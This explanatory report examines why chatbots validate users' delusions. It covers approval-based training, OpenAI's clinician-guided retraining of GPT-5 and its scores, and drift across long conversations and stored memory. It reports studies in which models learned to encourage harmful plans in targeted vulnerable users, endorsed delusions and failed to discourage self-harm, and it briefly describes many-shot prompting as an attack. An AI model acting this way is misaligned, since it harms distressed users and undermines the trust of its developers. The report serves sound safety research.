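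*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which people chose between chatbot replies. The share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable reply exceeded the share in which they chose the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

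The exceptions matter more for mental health. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study diverse values, it was −2.3 points, so those annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are more like Chatbot Arena's votes, because the person who wrote the message also rates the reply. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophancy than independent ones, because people with a false belief will tend to reward replies that agree with it. Comparing the two datasets can't settle whether this is true, because they differ in too many other ways.

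Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models directly, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question and scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Generating more replies to choose from increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. A reward signal can therefore look accurate on most questions and still make the model more sycophantic on a large minority.

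Training on approval might also teach a model to treat vulnerable users differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In therapy-like chats, some users wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs, and rewarded replies that supported the plan. The model learned to encourage them. Even when only 2% of users gave such ratings, it learned to identify them from hints in their background and behaved properly with everyone else.

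If a model encouraged harm in 80% of its chats with those 2%, a random sample would show the problem in only 1.6% of chats. An A/B test that reports averages could easily miss it. Standard sycophancy tests also often missed it, which casts some doubt on the tests OpenAI promised to add. However, the simulated users showed fairly obvious signs of being gullible or dependent, and the researchers designed the ratings to reward harm. The experiment shows that targeting can arise, but not how often it does in real products.

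The strongest evidence against approval reward as the main cause comes from models whose developers publish versions from each stage of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested whether three such models abandoned correct answers under pressure, agreed with users' opinions, and flattered or validated people who asked for advice. Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

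The advice test comes closest to measuring a validation failure. The score of Tülu 3, one of the models tested, rose from 47.5% to 74.5% when its developers trained it on written example replies, then barely changed after preference training, to 73.7%. This supports learned supportive style as a cause. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim et al., 2025) adds further support. In its experiment, tuning models to sound warm raised their error rate by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

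Yang and colleagues studied small models trained on published datasets and did not test live ratings from a product like ChatGPT. Many of the example replies came from larger commercial models that had already gone through preference training, so some of the sycophancy attributed to the examples may have come from rewarding those larger models for approval.

The answer may also depend on the kind of sycophancy. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Even before post-training, every model gave weight to a claim in the prompt. Dropping a correct answer merely because the user objected was largely absent before post-training but appeared in every version afterward. This second behavior is closer to what happens when a chatbot questions a delusion and the user argues back. But post-training includes example replies as well as rewards, so the result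 does not show that rewarding approval is the cause.

These findings fit together reasonably well if earlier training gives the model a tendency to agree and rewarding it for approval strengthens that tendency. The size of the effect depends on who gives the ratings and how much weight the company gives them. If so, OpenAI could plausibly have made GPT-4o much worse with one update, and withdrawing the update would still have left the earlier tendency to agree.

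### What the reversal left in place

Approval reward explains well why the April update's flattery appeared in answers to simple questions far outside mental health, and why it grew after OpenAI gave users' ratings a larger role. But the reversal was a poor test of this explanation because it removed the changes to feedback, memory and data at once, just after OpenAI had also rewritten the system prompt. A cleaner test would be to train the same update again without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal and compare the two models. OpenAI reported no result from such a test in its two statements.

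Sources disagree about which model OpenAI restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times report that it was a version from late March, known internally as GG. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* dates it to November 2024. The March version is better supported because the reporters drew on interviews with employees and could explain the choice. GG had improved at maths, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

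GG, the model OpenAI restored, was itself sycophantic. Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among them. OpenAI described GG as having "more balanced responses", but it could easily have been better than HH and still too agreeable. Neither description includes a score, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

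The restored model had probably learned from users' preferences too. People involved in training GPT-4o told the Wall Street Journal that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on their choices, according to a story carried by To Vima. OpenAI likewise described thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a normal part of teaching its models in its first statement, although it called the thumbs signal an addition in its post-mortem. The reversal therefore reduced the influence of user approval on training but did not remove it.

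Harmful conversations had begun before the update. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Adam Raine also died before the rollout. HH, the updated version, was the default for only a few days. In the reports coded by Morrin and colleagues, harm mostly began between April and September, so most of those people must have been using other versions.

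To address the cause itself, a company would have to change the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief, and they calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making agreement more common. In the example where the agreeable reply leads by 0.2, that penalty is 0.2, and the model would give the agreeable reply 20% of the time, as often as before training. To bring agreement below that rate, the company would need a larger penalty or better example replies earlier in training. It would also need a reliable way to detect agreement during training, which is hard when a model endorses a belief by omission.

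Dropping users' ratings would not necessarily solve the problem either, because many companies also use language models to score replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that could lead an automated judge to favour agreement. They then trained a small model with scoring instructions that either emphasised or played down each value. Emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with playing them down. The effect was modest, and the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it. Still, a company that removed the thumbs signal could bring back some of the same pressure by instructing its automated judge to reward warmth.

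## Retraining GPT-5 with clinicians

Withdrawing the April update restored an older GPT-4o, but it did not train any model in how to answer someone in psychosis. OpenAI tried to do that with GPT-5. On 3 October 2025, it replaced ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, with a version it had retrained with the help of more than 170 clinicians, and it published the results on 27 October.

### How OpenAI retrained the model

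OpenAI describes five steps. It mapped the kinds of harm that could occur and looked for them in test conversations, real chats and user research. It asked outside experts to review its definitions, then post-trained the model and changed the product. Finally, it measured the results and repeated the work where they fell short.

The early steps produced written guides, which OpenAI calls taxonomies. Each guide lists the features of one kind of sensitive conversation and describes good and bad replies. Separate guides covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance, in which a user becomes attached to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, obligations or wellbeing. OpenAI used the same guides to train and score the model.

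The clinicians were psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from a network of nearly 300 who have practised in 60 countries. They wrote ideal replies to mental-health prompts, analysed replies, rated the safety of different models' replies or gave general advice, and one person could do several of these jobs. Ideal replies suit the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate good examples, while ratings can help set reward signals. OpenAI does not say in its announcement how many ideal replies the clinicians wrote or how it used their ratings in training.

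OpenAI also revised its published rules of behaviour, the *Model Spec* (2025). The October edition made explicit that models should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress, and should pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, summarised the guidance as acknowledging feelings without reinforcing harmful or ungrounded beliefs. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026, so anyone judging a newer model should check the current wording.

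### Recognition or imitation?

The retraining presupposes that validation failures occur because the model misses warning signs. Before the update, OpenAI had conceded that GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", in a statement quoted by Landymore in *Delusional Thinking*. The guides were meant to help the model detect such signs, and the ideal replies were meant to show how it should respond.

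But the ideal replies could also work by replacing a supportive style the model had learned. A model that learned to comfort users from people consoling their friends would now have examples that combine comfort with doubt and a referral. Imitating them could improve its replies even if it had already recognized every delusion. Examples can change a model this much. Training on written replies made Tülu 3 far more sycophantic, and better replies might have the opposite effect. Clinicians' ratings could also counteract approval reward, if OpenAI used them as a reward signal. Before the update, OpenAI had also announced separate work on sycophancy, some of which may have gone into the same model.

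To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would have to ask the old and new versions whether a user shows signs of psychosis. It published scores for the replies but none for detection.

The update seems to have made the model more cautious in general, as well as better at recognition. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to OpenAI's safety report on the model, gives scores for 13 kinds of disallowed content. Twelve of the scores rose, including those for harassment, personal data and sexual content. The largest gains by far were in mental health and emotional reliance, as one would expect from targeted training.

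### What counts as a good answer to a delusion

Clinical guidance for psychosis recommends what Aquilina and colleagues call non-collusive empathy. The clinician acknowledges that the experience is real to the person, avoids agreeing with the belief, and turns the conversation towards coping, safety and professional help. Psychiatrists in acute care ask what a patient believes and how it affects them. They are cautious about questioning whether the belief is true, because a blunt challenge can make the patient defensive and damage the trust that treatment depends on.

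How much a chatbot should question a user's beliefs is less settled. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) presents seven yes-or-no criteria, written with psychologists and psychiatrists, for replies to users with psychosis. A reply fails if it validates the delusion or elaborates on it. It also fails if it challenges or questions the delusion, because the user may then look for more evidence to defend it. Other criteria penalise labelling the belief as a symptom, giving actionable advice and failing to suggest professional help.

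OpenAI's own sample reply to the user who fears that aircraft are stealing thoughts fails these criteria at least twice. It challenges the belief by stating that no outside force can do this, and it gives advice by listing calming exercises. The better reply to the woman with the number plates would also fail, since it tells her there is no sign that the plates carry messages. The criteria seem best suited to a single message followed by a quick referral. They are harder to apply to someone who comes back every day with the same belief, because a chatbot that never questions it may end up discussing it for weeks.

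OpenAI's clinicians disagreed too. When several of them judged whether a reply was desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. These figures overstate their consistency, because some of that agreement would occur by chance. If each clinician called half of the replies desirable, two of them would agree on 50% by chance, and 74% agreement would give a kappa of 0.48. If each called 80% desirable, they would agree on 68% by chance, and 74% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.19. The two raters who applied the criteria of Reese and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.80 across 448 judgements, perhaps because it is easier to agree on a narrow question than on a whole reply.

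### The October results

OpenAI reported three kinds of result. The automated-test column shows the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's guides, and the other two columns show how far undesired replies fell.

| Area | Automated test, August GPT-5 | Automated test, October GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | Live chats, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% | 39% fewer (n = 677) | 65% fewer |
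| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% fewer (n = 630) | 65% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% fewer (n = 507) | about 80% fewer |

Each automated test used more than 1,000 conversations. The clinicians' three samples total 1,814, which matches the "more than 1,800" replies that OpenAI says the clinicians reviewed. So the samples probably count replies from all the models compared, and the number from the new model alone would be smaller.

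Converting the automated scores to failure rates makes the columns comparable. For psychosis and mania, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. That is more than twice the drop the clinicians found, even though the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model that was more validating than the first GPT-5 and so should have made the improvement look bigger.

Disagreement among the clinicians may explain part of the gap. Suppose undesired replies really fell from 40% to 10%, a drop of 75%, and each clinician misjudges 15% of replies at random. Two such clinicians would agree about 75% of the time, within the range OpenAI reported. They would mark 43% of the old replies and 22% of the new ones as undesired, so the measured drop would be only 49%.

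The automated tests probably err in the other direction because OpenAI built them around cases in which its existing models had given poor answers. If a model failed 10% of conversations purely at random, and a tester reran it on only those conversations, it would pass about 90% of them without any retraining. Real failures depend heavily on the conversation, so the effect on GPT-5 must have been smaller, but some of the rise from 27% to 92% could have come from this selection. The fall in poor answers in live chats is better evidence of a real improvement because OpenAI did not pick those chats for the old model's mistakes.

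None of these figures shows how likely a distressed user is to get a bad reply. The tests use hard cases, so they overstate the risk. The percentage drops are given without a starting rate, so a 39% fall could be from 60% to 37% or from 10% to 6%.

OpenAI's later *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives an estimate closer to an everyday rate. OpenAI took a representative sample of past conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that 99.9973% of all replies complied with its mental-health policy. The same model scored 98.5% on conversations with simulated users designed to be difficult, a failure rate more than 500 times as high.

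The everyday figure, 27 bad replies per million, is also easy to misread because nearly all chats have nothing to do with mental health. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 100 messages per million showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If all 27 bad replies had answered such messages, more than a quarter of them would have received a bad reply. The true share is probably lower, because the policy also covers isolated delusions and the two estimates come from different models and months. OpenAI would need to publish the failure rate among the relevant conversations alone to settle the question.

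### Who set the standard

OpenAI wrote the guides, built the tests and reported the scores. This doesn't make the scores false, and the company has published several that reflect badly on its models. A score of 92% means that OpenAI's grader found 92% of replies consistent with OpenAI's guide. Those replies might not satisfy a particular psychiatrist, and the score doesn't measure whether they helped anyone. The blogger thezvi makes this objection to the company's later tests in *GPT 5.5*, arguing that they measure whether the model broke the policy but not whether the reply helped or harmed the user.

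A language model graded the main tests. This can work reasonably well, depending on the model. When Reese and colleagues compared three automated judges with human consensus, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.56 to 0.75. A majority vote of the three did no better than the best judge alone. OpenAI's October publications include no such figure for its grader.

Outside evidence is harder to match to the October update because the name ChatGPT-5 covers both the August and October versions. eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* reports that a psychiatrist and a psychologist posed as patients and found that ChatGPT-5 often encouraged delusions. When one of them claimed to be invincible and able to walk through traffic, the chatbot congratulated him. These findings may not apply to the retrained version. Results can also go out of date quickly. *LLM Spirals of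 Delusion* (2026), an independent audit, found that behaviour reversed completely when the researchers retested the same API endpoint two months later.

### Scores for later models

The gains from retraining can be lost in later models, because each new model goes through its own post-training. OpenAI has kept testing for mental health and emotional reliance since October 2025, so its system cards give some idea of whether the gains lasted.

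The next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, scored slightly lower than the October version in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). Its mental-health score fell from 94.4% to 88.3%, still far above the August version's 25.1%, and its emotional-reliance score fell from 98.6% to 94.5%. Early measurements in live chats suggested that the model did slightly better on mental health and slightly worse on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence.

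In the same tests, GPT-5 Thinking, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, scored 46.6% on mental health, about half the score of the retrained Instant model. This suggests that even a more capable model needs specific training, or at least specific instructions, to respond in these conversations as OpenAI wants.

In early 2026 OpenAI added harder tests in which a simulated user reacts to each reply, so a conversation can go wrong in ways a fixed script would miss. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.6* (2026) compares two models introduced in ChatGPT that August with their predecessors. Each model's score is the share of its messages that complied with policy.

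| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 98.4% | 98.7% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.6% | 96.5% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.1% | 98.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 99.1% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 98.1% | 96.1% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 97.7% | 96.5% | 91.1% |

Scores for psychosis and mania have stayed high, while those for self-harm have moved up and down. Self-harm scores fell by a statistically significant amount from the June update to GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI saw no increase in undesired replies when it tried the model with real users. In September, GPT-6 Astra improved on Sol in all three areas, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It also did better on conversations where no single message reveals the danger, which is where failing to recognize it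 should cause the most trouble.

A model that scores near 98% can still fail in a long chat. If each reply independently had a 98.1% chance of complying, about a third of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one violation. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so the real share should be lower.

Scores are reasonably safe to compare only within a single report. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and test conversations change, and that it reports scores for the latest versions of older models. The August 2025 model scored 50.7% on emotional reliance in October and 68.8% in a report published 16 days later. In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported a self-harm score of 92.4% for GPT-5.3 Instant, but the model's score in August was 81.6%. The rise from 27% in August 2025 to about 98% a year later is therefore not one continuous trend.

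### Recognising danger without acting on it

Aquilina and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the simple version of the missed-recognition explanation. The models in their study rated distress as at least moderate in most dangerous turns and often still failed to help. The full study covered 4,200 conversations with matched delusional and non-delusional users, who moved from casual talk through mild and moderate distress to thoughts of harm. How quickly the distress grew made no detectable difference on average.

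The delusion had a large effect, but its direction depended on the model. During the most dangerous phase, the small open model OLMo-3-7B pointed the user to help at least once in 66% of conversations without a delusion and 22% of those with one. For Qwen3-30B, the figures were 37% and 11%. GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B intervened more often when a delusion was present.

The weaker models seem to have failed because they went along with the user's story. Runs of replies that accepted the user's premises were associated with slightly more referrals in conversations without a delusion (a correlation of 0.26), but with fewer in conversations with one (−0.44). Aquilina and colleagues suggest that each unchallenged premise makes it harder for the model to change course when a crisis comes. Comforting the user was also riskier when the user was delusional. Among the open models' replies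 that validated feelings, 73% to 81% also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm in these conversations, compared with 28% to 38% in the matched conversations.

The researchers then tried to repair the four open models with instructions. Before each reply, the model separately produced an assessment or guidance, which the researchers inserted into the system prompt for that reply. One version assessed distress, another assessed whether the user held a delusional belief, and a third only drafted guidance on how to respond. Others combined an assessment with guidance. For comparison, the researchers tried a fixed safety prompt and a summary of the conversation so far.

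Only the combination of a delusion check and guidance reduced delusion confirmation by a statistically significant amount. The summary seemed to make confirmation worse, possibly because it made the model repeat the delusion before answering. Because guidance alone did not increase referrals, Aquilina and colleagues conclude that the models could respond appropriately but needed an explicit prompt to do so.

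If this is right, training a chatbot to detect distress more accurately would achieve little. The chatbot would have to learn that a delusion calls for a different kind of reply, which is roughly what OpenAI tried to teach with its guides and ideal replies. Aquilina and colleagues think GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 could have done so well because their training data rewarded comforting users without endorsing their beliefs. They did not test this, and the companies' models differ from the open ones in many other ways.

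The study also leaves out some common delusions. Its users believed that the chatbot was sentient, depended on it emotionally or thought they had a spiritual mission. None believed, as the user in OpenAI's aircraft example did, that someone was persecuting them. The comparison of instructions is also weak because the simulated users reacted to what the models wrote. The conversations diverged after a few turns, so a better result could come partly from an easier user.

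### The complaint that safer models are cold

Some users complain that retrained models have become cold or preachy. OpenAI's compliance scores can't show whether these users are right, because a curt reply with a hotline number may still comply with policy. But a chatbot can probably be safe without being cold. In simulations by Aquilina and colleagues, GPT-5.5 was about as safe as Claude Haiku 4.5 and less dismissive.

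OpenAI has tried to make its models both warmer and less preachy. It described GPT-5.1 Instant as more conversational than the earlier chat model. GPT-5.1 Instant also performed worse on mental health and emotional reliance, which fits the earlier finding that tuning models to sound warm makes them less reliable. But OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the new tone, and early results from live chats were mixed.

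OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and was less likely to refuse harmless ones or add "unnecessarily judgmental caveats". The comparison covered many kinds of sensitive requests, so it doesn't show how someone with a delusion would react to the replies. Tone is part of the treatment for such a person, because someone who feels judged may ignore a referral or move to a more agreeable chatbot, in which case OpenAI would also lose a customer.

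## Correcting drift in long conversations

A model that has learned to reply well to a delusion can stop doing so after several hundred messages. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". A safeguard against this drift can work only if the earlier messages in the chat are making the replies worse.

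### How earlier messages change a reply

The model stays the same during a chat, but the context it reads keeps growing. The original ChatGPT could read about 3,000 words at a time, so it lost the start of a conversation after a handful of exchanges. Some models can now read several hundred times as much. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) argues that chatbot-related delusions could not have taken their present form without this increase in capacity, because they depend on a continuous relationship with the chatbot.

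Models are also more likely to repeat a behaviour when the context contains more examples of it. Attackers exploit this by filling a prompt with examples of replies the model would normally refuse to give. A user with a delusion may do something similar by accident.

The chatbot's own replies add to the problem. Suppose that on Monday a chatbot tells the woman with the number plates that the plates form a pattern, and on Thursday she asks what the pattern wants her to do. A good answer has to contradict the chatbot's earlier reply as well as her belief. Aquilina and colleagues call this build-up of accepted premises "narrative debt". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, compares changing course in such a chat to steering a ship that is already moving.

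Some evidence points to drift inside the models. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, that separates the default assistant from characters the model can play. In one example, described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B moved away from the assistant end of this direction while talking to a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed such conversations with the same user messages but kept the activations within a safe range, the harmful behaviour decreased. This suggests that internal drift contributes to the failures, although the evidence comes from case studies in which a person or another model played the user.

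### How delusions build up in real chats

Mehta and colleagues looked for drift in 390,447 messages between chatbots and nineteen people who had experienced delusions while using them. A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

The researchers then estimated how a delusional message affects the messages that follow. There are four pathways, because the user and the chatbot can each influence themselves and each other. For each pathway, the researchers kept a running total of influence, z:

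z_t = e^(−λ) × (z_(t−1) + u_t)

Here t counts the messages of whoever is being influenced, and u_t is the number of new delusional messages from the source of the influence. At each turn, the formula adds the new messages to the running total, z, and shrinks the result. Influence fades at the decay rate λ, so half of it disappears after ln(2)/λ turns, its half-life. The coefficient β converts z into a change in the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that the next message endorses a delusion.

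The middle column below uses the published estimates to calculate the immediate effect of one delusional message for an average participant.

| Pathway | Half-life in turns | Effect on the odds that the next message is delusional | Average influence over all chats, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on itself | 2.52 | × 2.6 | 1.09 |
| User on themselves | 2.40 | × 2.1 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | × 1.7 | 0.38 |
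| User on chatbot | 0.46 | × 3.5 | 0.24 |

A user's delusional message has the largest immediate effect, but the effect fades quickly. By the chatbot's third reply, it raises the odds of a delusional reply by only about 6%, while a delusional message from the chatbot still raises them by about 74% three replies later. Averaged over all the chats, the chatbot's influence on itself was almost three times as strong as any other pathway. In about a quarter of chatbot messages, that influence raised the odds of endorsing a delusion more than sevenfold.

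A half-life of 2.5 turns is compatible with delusions that last for weeks, because new delusional replies arrive before the effect of the old ones has faded. After ten in a row, the accumulated influence is about four times that of a single reply. Length alone adds no influence in this model, so a long chat about cooking would build up none. The running total returns to zero at the start of each chat, so the estimates leave out any effect of stored memory.

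Mehta and colleagues also fitted a version of their model in which chatbots had no influence on users, and it explained the data significantly less well. This counts against the view that the delusions would have run the same course whatever the chatbot wrote. But the result only shows that a chatbot's messages help predict what the user writes next, and a third factor, such as a developing manic episode, could cause both.

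The finding about self-influence has a similar weakness. Two replies in a row may endorse a delusion simply because the subject has not changed. The labelling model also received the three preceding messages with each message it labelled, so neighbouring labels may share errors. An experiment that varied the chatbot's behaviour would give stronger evidence, but researchers can't ethically try to induce delusions in people.

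### Replaying real conversations

Researchers can experiment with the chatbot's side of a conversation by keeping the user's messages fixed. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) did this in *DelusionEval*, using logs from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm. The researchers divided the logs into stretches of up to 20 messages and selected 589 in which the original chatbot had shown at least one of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming to be sentient or discouraging self-harm.

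For each user message, the model under test received the real conversation up to that point and generated a reply, which the researchers scored and then discarded. For the next user message, the model again received the original chatbot's replies instead of its own, so every model was tested on the same conversations.

To measure drift, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 more of the conversation that preceded each excerpt. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the model failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies without the extra messages and in 41.1% with 350 earlier messages. More context also led to more delusional replies and less discouragement of violence.

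Copying earlier bad replies may explain some of the drift in long conversations, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. After adjusting for how often earlier replies showed the same behaviour, the researchers found that each extra 100 messages still raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points. Expressions of friendship, romance or a unique bond rose by about 6 points, and discouragement of harm fell by about 4. Conversation length had no clear effect on sycophancy, so drift may not involve growing flattery.

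The 30.0% and 41.1% figures come from partly different conversations, because only stretches with 350 earlier messages could count toward the second. Those later stretches may have been harder, which could explain some of the rise. Failing to discourage self-harm is also different from encouraging it, and GPT-5.4 never facilitated self-harm in the main test.

The main test used only the short stretches. It found large differences between models on two of the behaviours most relevant to validation failures.

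| Model | Replies endorsing a delusion | Replies discouraging self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% |

The original chatbots' figure of 85.4% is a misleading baseline because the researchers chose stretches of conversation in which those chatbots had behaved badly. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it endorsed delusions less than half as often when it answered the same messages again. Comparing GPT-5.4's replies with the new GPT-4o replies is fairer, and the rate still falls from 36.7% to 1.2%.

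Newer models have not always done better. GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better than the smaller Haiku 4.5. Changing the reasoning setting made little difference. The scores are approximate, since the automated judging method had matched human labels only 77.9% of the time.

Real products may do worse than these figures suggest. The replays left out stored memories and the products' own system prompts, and Moore and colleagues suspect such features may help explain why the original GPT-4o replies were worse than the new ones.

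### When more context helps

More context does not make every model worse. Nicholls and colleagues tested five models with a conversation between GPT-5 Instant and a researcher playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. Each model answered a set of worrying messages from Lee after reading none of the conversation, its first 50 turns or all 116.

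GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to do worse as the context grew. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly. They often took responsibility for earlier mistakes so that the user, Lee, would not feel betrayed when they changed direction. Drift is therefore not inevitable in language models.

This is hard to reconcile with the decline that Moore and colleagues found in GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model. Differences between the conversations tested may explain it. By the end of his conversation, Lee believes he can edit reality, so the full history makes the danger obvious. Earlier messages in real chats may contain fewer warning signs and more ordinary or affectionate talk. The real logs are better evidence of what users face, since Nicholls and colleagues tested only one role-played conversation.

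### Stored memory and fresh starts

Stored memory can carry the effects of one chat into the next. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested models with two weeks of real context from 38 users. Adding context tended to make the models more agreeable. The largest increases were associated with memory profiles, which summarise what a product knows about a user.

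The way a product creates memories may matter too. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that models with memory systems were more sycophantic than models that read the earlier chats, and that extracting memories contributed substantially. One possible reason is that a short note leaves out doubts. A conversation in which the chatbot questioned the number-plate code might be saved as "User is decoding messages in number plates".

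In *PersistBench* (2026), turning memory off substantially reduced sycophancy in all five models tested, but about 30% of replies still failed. The true failure rate may be lower, because the automated judge could still see the user's stored beliefs and may have counted some chance agreement with them as sycophancy.

Memory controls also work only if the user operates them, and someone who believes a chatbot knows them as nobody else does is unlikely to erase its memory. A company could instead limit what its product stores, or start new chats without old memories.

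But a fresh start removes warning signs along with delusional premises. It would probably have helped the three models that did worse as Lee's conversation grew, but also removed the evidence that led Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant to intervene. This could be dangerous if someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and asks a harmless-looking question in the next.

In May 2026, OpenAI described safety summaries, which are notes meant to preserve earlier signs of danger. A separate model writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, separate from ChatGPT's general memory, and uses them only when they bear on a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to notice danger that emerges gradually within a chat.

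| Type of danger | Improvement in safe replies, one long chat | Improvement in safe replies, several chats |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

OpenAI does not give the starting rates here or in its October 2025 results. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained errors.

The larger problem for validation failures is that this work covers suicide, self-harm and violence but not delusions. It also addresses missed recognition more than drift. A safety summary can make the model more cautious, but the accepted premises remain in the chat and can still influence the reply.

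### Training models to stay steady or recover

OpenAI tested its retrained GPT-5 on long conversations based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail in them. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" in longer conversations. It did not say how long the conversations were, or whether the figure was a percentage of replies or of whole conversations.

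The published comparison covers users who asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide. A chatbot could refuse every such request, as it must, and still validate the unemployed man's belief that his family would be better off without him. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the model responds to hopelessness in a long chat, and no evidence about how it responds to delusions.

A company can also train a model to recover after a bad reply. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing recovery separately, because some harmful replies are inevitable when chatbots send billions of messages a week. Anthropic tests it by asking its newer models to continue real conversations from older Claude models, whose replies the newer models read as their own.

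In conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm, Anthropic judged 91% of Claude Opus 4.5's replies appropriate and 73% of Sonnet 4.5's, but only 36% of the older Opus 4.1's. The models recovered from sycophancy much less often, with rates of 10% for Opus 4.5, 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 37% for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had not selected the sycophancy conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better score to training that emphasised pushing back, which users sometimes found excessive.

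Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of guidance chats where users objected to its replies, and in 9% of those where they did not. To prepare models for such objections, Anthropic wrote artificial conversations about relationships that reproduced common ones, and used them to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview.

Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when continuing real relationship chats in which earlier models had been sycophantic. The improvement extended to other subjects. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much the new training contributed, because much else changed between the models. Opus 4.7 still endorsed delusions in about one in eight of the relevant DelusionEval replies.

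Companies can also intervene during a chat. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that escalation weakened when the model received a running score of how delusional the user's language had become. Such a score would let a company respond to a gradual change even if no single message seemed alarming.

### Which 2025 safeguards acted on drift

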